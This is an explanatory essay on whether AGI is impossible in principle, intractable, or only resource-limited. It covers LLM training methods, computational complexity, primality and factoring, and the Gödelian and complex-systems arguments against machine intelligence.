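# Are Current Training Methods Too Slow for Artificial General Intelligence, or Is It Impossible?

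## AGI, training and computational difficulty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks humans can do. Some critics argue that current training methods would need too much time, data or computation to produce AGI, while others argue that no such machine is possible. Evaluating either claim requires some knowledge of machine learning, which explains how current systems get their abilities, and of the theory of computation, which gives "too hard" and "impossible" exact meanings.

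### AGI, human-level and human-like

The definition above is close to one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who speaks of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition tied to humans and to cognitive tasks is not really general, since it leaves out physical skills such as walking. The paper argues that the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks is a better measure.

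*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI systems against a single well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. The tests are adapted from psychological tests for people, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new memories. Both models are now old. The scheme leaves out motor skills and specialised professional know-how, and it does not require the combined knowledge of all educated people. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) instead emphasises open-endedness, meaning that a general intelligence can apply any belief to any new problem. For example, a person can play chess, work out why the opponent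 has stormed out of the room, and use the episode years later in a novel.

Human-level means performing tasks as well as people do, while human-like means behaving as people would. A chess program can play far above human level without being human-like. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) sorted games from an online chess site into nine bands of player skill, with about 500,000 positions in each, and counted how often a program chose the move the human had made. Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, did so in 33 to 41% of positions. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched made it weaker but not more human-like. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted even fairly weak players' moves better than the weaker versions did.

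The researchers then trained a network, Maia, on human games, with the human's next move as its target. It matched up to 52.9% of moves, and each version did best on players near the skill level it had learned from. The lowest version learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, on a site where the average is about 1525, so its target was the play of weak players, mistakes included. More recently Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained one network design towards both goals. With engine games as training data, it added over 100 points on the Elo rating scale to Leela, a leading chess engine, which went on to beat Stockfish in tournaments. With human games, the same design predicted 57.1% of human moves, against 51.6% for the original Maia on the same test. (No program that names one move per position can reach 100%, because people of different skill choose different moves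 in the same position.)

### How developers train a current model

A large language model is a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are learned in training rather than set by hand. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

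The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) criticizes most developers for disclosing little about how they train their models. Open models are easier to follow. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of models whose data and code have been released by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token.

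In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text. This stage uses most of the computation and gives the model most of its knowledge. The team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pre-training data are synthetic, meaning that programs generated them.

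Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the training program records a loss of −ln(0.25), about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be about 0.11. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These rates together form the gradient, and the program uses them to move every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

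new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. In practice the loss is an average over a batch of examples, and the program repeats the step on batch after batch. A gradient gives only the slope at the current weights, so it doesn't show whether much better weights lie further away. After pre-training, the K2 Team continued training with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, while increasing the amount of text the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

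**Reinforcement learning.** In the next stage, the model produces whole answers or sequences of actions and learns from a reward instead of a known next token. When quality is a matter of taste, developers often train a second model on human preferences to assign the reward. When a program can check the answer, they can do without the second model. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in the reinforcement-learning data comes with an automatic test of correctness, which avoids the risk that a second model's errors would swamp the training signal.

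A common training procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model answers the same question several times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. A gradient step then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

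The K2 Team trained five separate copies in this way, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. DeepSeek also trained separate experts, but combined them through distillation, in which one student model learns to reproduce the outputs of its teachers. The methods are similar across labs, though the details vary. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and distillation as the standard recipe, and attributes essentially all of the model's gains in this stage to better tasks and practice environments. This is the developers' account of their own model, but it is consistent with the others. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, like pre-training, change the weights by gradient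 steps, so "gradient-based training" covers all three.

**Extra computation when answering.** Once training ends the weights stay fixed, but the amount of computation used on a question can still vary. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token requires another run through the network and becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer chain uses more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra steps answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and correctly answered the coffee bean.

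### Computable problems and the growth of running time

In the theory of computation, a problem is a general question with many instances. "Is this whole number prime?" is a problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one instance. An algorithm solves the problem only if it gives the right answer on every instance, and a problem is computable if such an algorithm exists.

Some problems are uncomputable. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could always decide this. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and no such H can exist.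 The proof holds even for computers with unlimited time and memory. A program can still answer correctly in a great many cases, but not in all of them.

For computable problems, the issue is how much computation they require. Theorists measure this by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n². It is exponential if the number of steps is multiplied by a constant factor greater than 1 each time n increases by 1, as with 2ⁿ.

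| n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

Faster computers help little when the number of steps an algorithm takes grows exponentially with the input size n. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle an input about 32 times as large if the algorithm takes n² steps, but only about ten units larger if it takes 2ⁿ. A problem is called tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This is a rough guide to what can be solved in practice, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps works well for n = 10.

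### NP-hardness and reductions

The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, in the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2, the numbers 4 and 5 add up to 9. Checking a proposed answer is quick for any list because it only requires addition. Finding an answer may be slow, since a list of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. Some methods are faster than trying every subset, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every instance.

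NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. Subset-sum is NP-hard, and so are hundreds of practical problems in scheduling, routing and design.

Theorists establish such results by reduction, which uses a solver for one problem to solve another. For example, the partition problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. A subset-sum solver can settle this if it is given half the list's total as its target. A fast algorithm for subset-sum would therefore give a fast algorithm for partition, so if partition has no fast algorithm, neither does subset-sum. Hardness carries over only from the problem already known to be hard to the problem the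 solver addresses. Van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction in their claimed proof that no efficient procedure can learn human-like behaviour.

The claim that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm rests on the conjecture that P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP. Most computer scientists believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Most hardness results depend on a similar unproven assumption. Results about learning often need stronger assumptions, such as that NP-hard problems stay hard even for algorithms that make random choices, or that certain codes cannot be broken in any reasonable time.

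### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness is about the worst case, where an algorithm has to solve even the hardest instances of each size. An NP-hard problem can still contain large families of easy instances. Suppose a subset-sum list has 100 positive whole numbers, all below 1,000, so that their total is below 100,000. A program can go through the list and record every sum it can make so far. This takes about 100 × 100,000, or 10 million, steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. The difficult instances have numbers with many digits, which would make the record impossibly long.

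A problem's difficulty therefore depends on which instances it includes. Its typical difficulty also depends on how often each instance occurs, so a worst-case theorem does not establish it. Accepting an approximate answer can make some NP-hard problems easier, because a good approximation is easy to find, but for others finding even a rough one is NP-hard.

### Learning from samples

In the standard mathematical model of learning, an example is a pair (x, y), such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. Some process generates these pairs according to a distribution D, which assigns a probability to each possible pair. The learner has no direct access to D. It receives a limited number of independent samples from D and has to produce a rule h that gives a y for any x. In van Rooij and colleagues' version, x is a situation and y is something a person might do in it.

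The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a new pair drawn from D. A common standard for success is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most ε. The δ allows for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative. Some theorems use a much weaker standard and require only a rule that beats guessing by a small margin.

A learning problem can require few samples but an enormous amount of computation. Suppose a learner chooses among N possible rules, one of which is perfect. A rule with error above ε agrees with all of m samples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule fits all the samples is therefore below N × e^(−εm), which falls below δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. Let the rules be all programs of up to 1,000 bits, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them, and let ε and δ both be 0.01. About 70,000 samples suffice,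 a tiny dataset by current standards. But a learner that tries programs one after another until one fits those samples may have to test about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. When theorists call a learning problem intractable, they often mean that this search takes too much computation, and more data would not shorten it.

Samples alone also don't determine the correct outputs for other inputs. The pairs 1→1, 2→4 and 3→9 fit the rule n², which gives 16 for n = 4, but they fit n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) equally well, which gives 22. A learner that picks n² has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, in this case for the simpler formula. Whether the bias helps depends on the distribution, and a guarantee of low error under D does not cover examples from a different distribution.

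## What "AI cannot reach general intelligence" can mean

The claim that AI cannot reach general intelligence may mean any of four things. The first is impossibility in principle, which means that no machine could have AGI, whatever its design and however much time and memory it had. Intractability for every method means that a machine with AGI could exist, but every method of finding it needs resources that grow out of reach as the problem gets larger. Intractability for one method means that this is true of a particular method or family of methods, such as gradient-based training, but may not be true of others. A resource limit, the most modest claim, means that a method would work but its users lack the data, chips, energy or money.

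These claims need different proofs, and evidence that refutes one can leave the others standing. Ordinary computing has a clear example of each.

### Impossibility in principle

If general intelligence is impossible for AI in principle, no machine could reach it, even with unlimited time and memory. Mathematicians have proved claims of this kind, such as that no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

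AGI only has to do what people can do, so to prove it impossible, a critic has to show that people can do some task that no program can. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, but people cannot solve it either. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. It would run forever exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have worked on that conjecture for more than 250 years without settling it.

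One working AGI would refute the claim that no program can have general intelligence, and so would a proof that some program has the required behaviour, even if that program is too large to build. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses such a program in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose a test of intelligence consists of a typed conversation of at most 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30. A table could list every possible partial conversation, each with a reply that a person might give. The program looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply. The table has about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, but it is finite, so the program exists in the mathematical sense.

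*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) dismisses programs of this kind as irrelevant to the philosophy of mind, because enough memory reduces the inference they perform to a minimum. That may be a good reason to deny that the table thinks, but it does not support the claim that no machine could produce the behaviour, since that claim allows unlimited memory. A critic who still holds that AI cannot reach general intelligence has to argue that general intelligence involves more than behaviour in tests of limited length.

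### Intractability for every method

This claim covers every present and future procedure for a problem whose instances can grow without limit. One example is subset-sum, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. A faster method than trying every subset is to split the list in half, list all the sums each half can make, and look for one sum from each half that together equal the target. With 100 numbers, each half has 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵, which is demanding but feasible. With 300 numbers, the same method needs about 10⁴⁵ sums per half. If P differs from NP, no future method will solve every list in polynomial time.

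A proof of this kind for AGI would start from a problem already known to be hard and reduce it to the problem of building AGI. It would also have to show that the theorem applies to what developers are doing, because hardness theorems describe how computing time grows over a whole family of instances, while developers need to succeed on only one case of a particular size. A polynomial-time method for the whole family would refute the theorem. Building a single AGI would not strictly contradict it, just as solving one long subset-sum list would not show that P equals NP, but it would show that developers did not have to solve the problem the theorem describes.

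The claim that AI would need infeasible resources can be about finding the program or about running it. Someone who accepts that the lookup table exists can still make the claim about running. In Aaronson's version, every program that passes the Turing test (holding a typed conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's) needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. The table would then be close to the best possible program. Aaronson notes that this version is awkward because growth rates describe ever longer conversations, and human conversations are finite. Van Rooij and colleagues make the claim about finding. Their theorem concerns the work of learning the program from examples of human behaviour, even if the finished program runs quickly.

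### Intractability for one method

The simplest way to test whether a number is prime is trial division, which means dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to its square root. For a 300-digit number, that can take about 10¹⁵⁰ divisions. A computer doing 10¹⁸ divisions a second would need about 10¹²⁴ years. Dividing only by primes reduces the work by a factor of a few hundred, which makes no practical difference.

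Other methods test whether a number is prime without searching for divisors. By a theorem of Fermat's, if p is prime and a is a whole number from 1 to p − 1, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For example, 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91, which proves that 91 is not prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13. One choice of a is not always enough, because 3⁹⁰ does leave remainder 1. Michael Rabin's test uses a stricter check, which an odd composite number fails for at least three quarters of the possible values of a. The chance that such a number passes with 40 random choices of a is below one in 10²⁴. With repeated squaring, each round for a 300-digit number takes about 1,000 squarings and at most as many further multiplications, and a laptop finishes the test in well under a second.

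Rabin's test leaves a tiny chance of error. An earlier test by Gary Miller makes no random choices, but its guarantee of running in polynomial time depends on an unproven hypothesis about prime numbers (PrimePages, *Finding primes & proving primality*). In a 1986 talk paraphrased in the blog post *Favorite Theorems* (2004), the complexity theorist Juris Hartmanis described primality as "hanging onto a cliff above P", its grip loosening daily. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), in *PRIMES is in P*, gave the first polynomial-time test that needs neither random choices nor an unproven assumption. They had circulated it in August 2002 and won the 2006 Gödel Prize for it, according to SIGACT's citation, *2006 Gödel Prize* (2006).

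To prove that a method is intractable, a critic has to show how the number of steps it needs grows with the size of the problem, as the number of divisions does in trial division. A proof or demonstration that the same method scales would refute the claim. Success with a different method doesn't refute it, just as Rabin's test did not make trial division any faster.

Factoring a number seems to be much harder than showing that it is composite, which primality tests can do without finding its factors. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring on an ordinary computer, and nobody has proved that there is none. Theorists doubt that factoring is NP-hard, and a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether such a method exists. Peter Shor published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers in 1994, although the largest number anyone has reliably factored with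 it is 21. "We know no fast method" is therefore a weaker claim than "there is no fast method", and the second claim has to specify which machines it covers.

### A resource limit

A resource limit applies to a particular method, job and budget. In September 2026, an engineer at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a public list of challenges, using about 4,900 days of graphics processor (GPU) time. The job would have taken more than 13 years on one GPU, or about ten days on 490 if the work divided evenly. Someone with one GPU and a month could not have done it, but only because the budget was too small.

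To establish a resource limit, a critic has to estimate how much of the resource the method needs and how much its users can obtain by a certain date. The claim fails if the supply grows enough or someone finds a way to make the method need less. It should therefore include a figure and a date, and it can become outdated even if the original estimates were sound.

The size of the problem also matters. More processors were enough to factor the 260-digit RSA-260, but the running time of the method used, the number field sieve, grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. By the usual estimate, a 617-digit number, a common size for encryption keys, would take roughly a hundred billion times as much work, or more than a trillion GPU-years. No realistic purchase of processors would be enough for that, so progress would require a different method or a different kind of machine.

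### Two inferences that fail

If general intelligence is impossible in principle, every method fails, and if it is intractable for every method, it is intractable for each particular one. Neither inference works in reverse. Someone who knew only trial division could have correctly calculated that testing whether a 300-digit number is prime would take longer than the stars will last. They would have been wrong to conclude that nobody could ever do it, because the calculation applied only to trial division. Similarly, showing that gradient-based training is too slow for some task does not show that every other method is too slow, which would take a further argument. Even that argument would not establish impossibility in principle, which means failure even with unlimited time.

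Long failure to find a fast method is evidence, not proof, that none exists. Mathematicians have studied factoring intensively for decades, so a fast method, if there is one, is probably hard to find. Primality testing shows that a long search can eventually succeed, though it was a less difficult case because good randomised tests existed more than twenty years before the 2002 result.

The opposite mistake is to infer "feasible soon" from "possible in principle". The lookup table is possible in principle but would not fit in the universe. Van Rooij and colleagues accuse the AI field of making this mistake by treating the idea that cognition is a form of computation as if it showed that engineers can build a human-like mind, and soon. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." This inference is invalid whether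 or not their theorem succeeds.

They take "possible in principle" to mean computable and "possible in practice" to mean tractable. The second definition is only approximate and can be wrong in both directions. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, the running time of the original 2002 primality test grows roughly as the twelfth power of the number of digits, and later work reduced the exponent to about six. Both bounds are polynomial. Leaving constant factors aside, the original bound for a 300-digit number is about 10³⁴ steps, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second over 300 million years. The improved bound is about 10¹⁷ steps, which would take the same machine a tenth of a second. Factoring has no known polynomial-time method on ordinary computers, yet a second challenge number, of 270 digits, was factored within three weeks of RSA-260. A claim about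 what will soon be feasible therefore needs an estimate of the steps required at the actual problem size and of the machines that will be available to perform them.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable procedure that is certain to find it. This is a fair demand if "inevitable" means guaranteed. But a method with no guarantee can support a developer's weaker claim that success is likely. The number field sieve, for example, has no such guarantee but can factor numbers of moderate size.

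### Naming the tasks, the standard and the resources

All four claims are vague until someone specifies which tasks count, what counts as success and what resources the machine may use. These choices can change whether a claim is true. If the tasks include answering every mathematical question, the halting problem rules out AGI, but people also lack general intelligence by that standard. Stockfish succeeds at chess if success means winning, but fails in most positions if it means choosing the moves that people choose. The lookup table can hold a conversation only if its memory may be larger than anyone could build.

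Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes these choices part of the definition. The paper treats AGI as a relation, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the system, T is a family of tasks and μ is a distribution over them. Π measures performance, and B is a budget of computation, memory, samples, time and calls to outside tools. The system must meet nine conditions, including transfer (experience with earlier tasks improves performance on new ones) and robustness (small changes to a task do little harm). The condition called breadth is

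P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from μ.

With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, for example, the system must score at least 0.8 on at least 95% of the tasks, weighted by how often they occur. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone supplies the missing terms, and that predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error.

The demand for precision is reasonable, but the theorems add little support to it. According to the first, a system can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the system does well, then all of it on a task the system does badly, with the pass mark in between. The system therefore passes the test of breadth in the first case and fails it in the second, but the proof doesn't show that it meets other conditions, such as transfer, in the first case. The result is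 also close to a restatement of the definition, because any average over tasks depends on their weights. Researchers can give the score a definite meaning by fixing the weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they weighted ten cognitive domains equally.

Another theorem correctly shows that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score over all possible weightings of the tasks equals its score on its worst task. A guarantee for every weighting, or distribution, is therefore a guarantee for the worst task. Majumdar infers that there is no AGI independent of the distribution, but this does not follow, because a system might pass every task on the list.

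Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy AGI. The proof mixes in a task the system fails, with weight η, but it requires η to be larger than δ, the failure rate the definition allows, so the change is not arbitrarily small. Small changes are often harmless. Let r be the system's current failure rate, and measure a change by the largest difference it makes to the probability of any set of tasks. The failed tasks are one such set, so a change of size η can raise the failure rate to at most r + η. Breadth therefore survives whenever η ≤ δ − r. For example, a system that fails 3% of tasks, with 5% allowed, keeps its breadth under any change of up to two percentage points. An arbitrarily small change can destroy breadth only if the system's failure rate is already at the limit.

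A theorem on robustness wrongly states that a system fails the robustness condition if a change to the tasks causes a large drop in performance on any nonzero fraction of them. The condition permits such drops on a fraction δ of tasks, so a system with drops on 1% of tasks passes when δ is 5%. The last step of the proof works only when δ is zero.

The most ambitious result is that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's systems must stay within a budget. If the budget is a fixed number of steps and the list of tasks is finite, a checker can run the system on every task and add up the results. The question may be undecidable for infinite families of tasks, but that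 would need a separate proof. Even then, a checker could be right about many particular systems.

None of this is evidence that AGI is impossible. The undecidability theorem even assumes that at least one system satisfies the definition. The useful part of the paper is its list of things to specify, which the chess and lookup-table examples justify without a theorem. A forecast that specifies its tasks, pass mark and budget may be wrong, but it is not a category error.

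### Where the main arguments belong

The table groups the main arguments by the claim each would support if sound. Parity, in the fifth row, is the task of deciding whether a hidden selection of input bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s.

| Argument | Claim it would support | What it also has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Gödelian arguments: people can recognise truths that no given program can prove | Impossibility in principle | That human insight really exceeds every program |
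| Complex-systems arguments: no mathematical model can capture a mind | Impossibility in principle | That AGI requires such a model |
| Every program that passes a long Turing test is exponentially inefficient | Intractability for every method, in running the machine | That no program does much better than the lookup table |
| The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues on learning human-like behaviour | Intractability for every method, in finding the machine by learning from samples | That the formal problem matches the one developers face |
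| Gradient-based training cannot efficiently learn parity and similar tasks | Intractability for one method | That AGI requires learning such tasks in this way |
| Data, chips, energy or money will run short | Resource limit | That needs exceed supply by a stated date and no cheaper method appears |

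## Arguments that no computer could have general intelligence

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use a theorem of logic to argue that human mathematicians can do something no program can. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the physics of complex systems that nobody can obtain the mathematical model an AGI would have to run. Both arguments are for the strongest of the four claims, that AGI is impossible in principle.

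### The Gödelian argument

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply mechanically. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. Suppose F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. If F proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because proofs can be checked mechanically, and that amounts to proving the negation of G. F therefore has no proof of G, so G is true.

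Lucas, in a 1961 article, and Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), used this result to argue that the mind is not a computer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person's mathematical ability came from a program, everything the person could ever prove would be a theorem of some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, because people reason consistently about mathematics.
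3. F therefore cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore establish something that F cannot, so F does not capture the person's ability. Since F could be any formal system, no program captures it.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that the person can see that G is true. Nobody disputes Gödel's theorem, but his reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*. F can prove that conditional statement too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To assert G outright, the person has to know that F is consistent. Logicians are confident that simple systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, are consistent because they understand what the axioms mean. But the F in this argument would have to cover everything a person could ever prove, and it might run to billions of lines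 with no readable meaning. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) also identifies this premise as the doubtful one.

Experts can be wrong about even a short set of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years building one from which he hoped to derive arithmetic. In 1902, while the second volume of his work was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that the axioms led to a contradiction.

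Frege's mistake also counts against the premise that people reason consistently. Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so the argument should concern what they could establish beyond doubt after correction. But programs can make and correct mistakes too. A program could declare every formal system consistent, keep searching each one for a contradiction, and withdraw its verdict if it found one. It would eventually settle on the right answer for every system, although nobody could always tell when it had settled. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because it limits what a system can prove without ever retracting anything. Mathematicians similarly treat their axioms as consistent unless they find a contradiction. Alan Turing argued in a 1947 lecture, long before Lucas's article, that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine could show if it were not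 expected to be infallible.

In a 1967 reply to Lucas, Paul Benacerraf showed that the argument establishes only that three claims cannot all be true: that a person's mathematical ability is equivalent to F, that the person knows this, and that the person knows F to be consistent. Lucas rejects the first. One could just as well reject either of the other two, and conclude that people may be equivalent to a program that they cannot identify or cannot verify. People also have similar blind spots. C. H. Whiteley's 1962 example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

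Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that no computer could, in principle, match an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and memory. Real mathematicians will only ever prove a finite number of theorems, and a program that prints exactly those theorems exists in the same sense as Aaronson's lookup table. AGI does not have to match abilities that no human will ever exercise, and no job or examination requires anyone to establish the truth of the Gödel sentence of a program equivalent to their own mind.

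Penrose would reply that people see the truth of G through a general understanding that they also use in ordinary life. Gödel's theorem does not support this further claim. As Simon notes, people might know every Gödel sentence and still deal with the everyday world purely by computation.

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible for two reasons. They said that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run on a computer. Their second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) sets out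 the argument's statistical side and replies to objections.

They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be described by explicit equations. Simon lists the seven features the book uses to identify a complex system. Its elements come and go, and how they interact depends on what kind of element each is. Several physical forces act at once. Energy flows in from outside, so the system doesn't settle into equilibrium. Its boundary keeps shifting, and small differences in its starting state can grow into large ones (chaos). It is also non-ergodic, which roughly means that the averages over everything it might have done can't be worked out from its behaviour over time.

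The argument in the 2026 paper has five steps:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems behave non-ergodically.
3. Learning theory guarantees that a trained model will perform well only if its training data and the data it later meets come from the same fixed distribution. A non-ergodic process does not provide one.
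4. Training therefore cannot produce an adequate model of human intelligence, and nobody can write the equations down by hand either.
5. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Without an adequate model, no computer can reproduce the behaviour.

On this account, faster hardware would not help because the model is missing. The argument does not depend on anything non-physical in the mind, and Landgrebe and Smith call their position a strict form of materialism.

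### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The formal definition starts with a set of possible states, a probability for each region of states, and a rule T that takes each state to the next without changing those probabilities. The system is ergodic if every region that T maps exactly onto itself has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the states do not split into two regions, each with some chance of occurring, that the system never moves between. For such a system George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that, for almost every starting state x and any measurable quantity f with a finite average,

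(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows.

The left side is the average over time in a single run. The right side, the ensemble average, is the average over all the states the system could be in.

Tossing a fair coin every minute is an ergodic process, because the share of heads in one long run approaches one half, which is also the average over many separate runs. Tossing the coin once and writing down that same result every minute for ever is non-ergodic. The average over many runs is still one half, but any single run is all heads or all tails.

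Landgrebe and Smith take their own example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor is the square root of that, about 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. For a player who starts with $100, the two averages soon have nothing to do with each other:

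| Rounds | Average wealth over all players | Wealth with equal wins and losses | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about 52 cents | about 14% |
| 1,000 | about $1.5 × 10²³ | practically nothing | about 1 in 7,000 |

A few players become enormously rich and pull the average up, while nearly everyone else is ruined. Someone who decided to play based only on the average would be making a terrible mistake.

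The gamble is also easy to model. After n rounds with k wins, wealth is the starting amount times 1.5ᵏ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and a standard formula gives the probability of k wins. A short program can simulate any number of players. A learner that watches a single player for a few dozen rounds can learn the two multipliers and estimate how often each occurs. The copied coin is even easier to model, since after one observation every later result is certain. Ordinary coin tosses, by contrast, are ergodic, yet no one can predict the next one better than chance.

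So whether a process is ergodic does not determine whether it is predictable. Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this point when they warn that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems". The warning is reasonable, but it weakens the argument. If some non-ergodic processes are easy to model, non-ergodicity alone cannot make the brain impossible to model, and the argument must depend on the other features on the list. The same is true of their everyday example, an idealised bottle of water that is ergodic at rest and becomes non-ergodic when heated or shaken. Engineers still design boilers and pumps using models that are accurate enough for the purpose.

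### What follows when the distribution changes

The step from non-ergodicity to learning also confuses non-ergodicity with a change in distribution between training and use. The distribution can change even if both sources are ergodic, as when a learner trains on a fair coin and then faces a biased one. It can also stay the same when the process is non-ergodic, as when a learner trains on many separate runs of the copied coin and then meets another run.

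A better version of the argument starts from the fact that human history has happened only once, and all training data come from its past. Nobody can sample other histories to learn what the next decade might hold, so a model may encounter situations unlike anything in its data. Landgrebe and Smith claim that this will always be true for human intelligence and its environment, and that good test results therefore don't guarantee future performance.

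Taken literally, the claim about guarantees is too strong. As with Majumdar's breadth condition, a change in the distribution can raise the error rate by no more than the size of the change, so some guarantee still holds after a small change. The claim is right about large changes, because they make this guarantee worthless.

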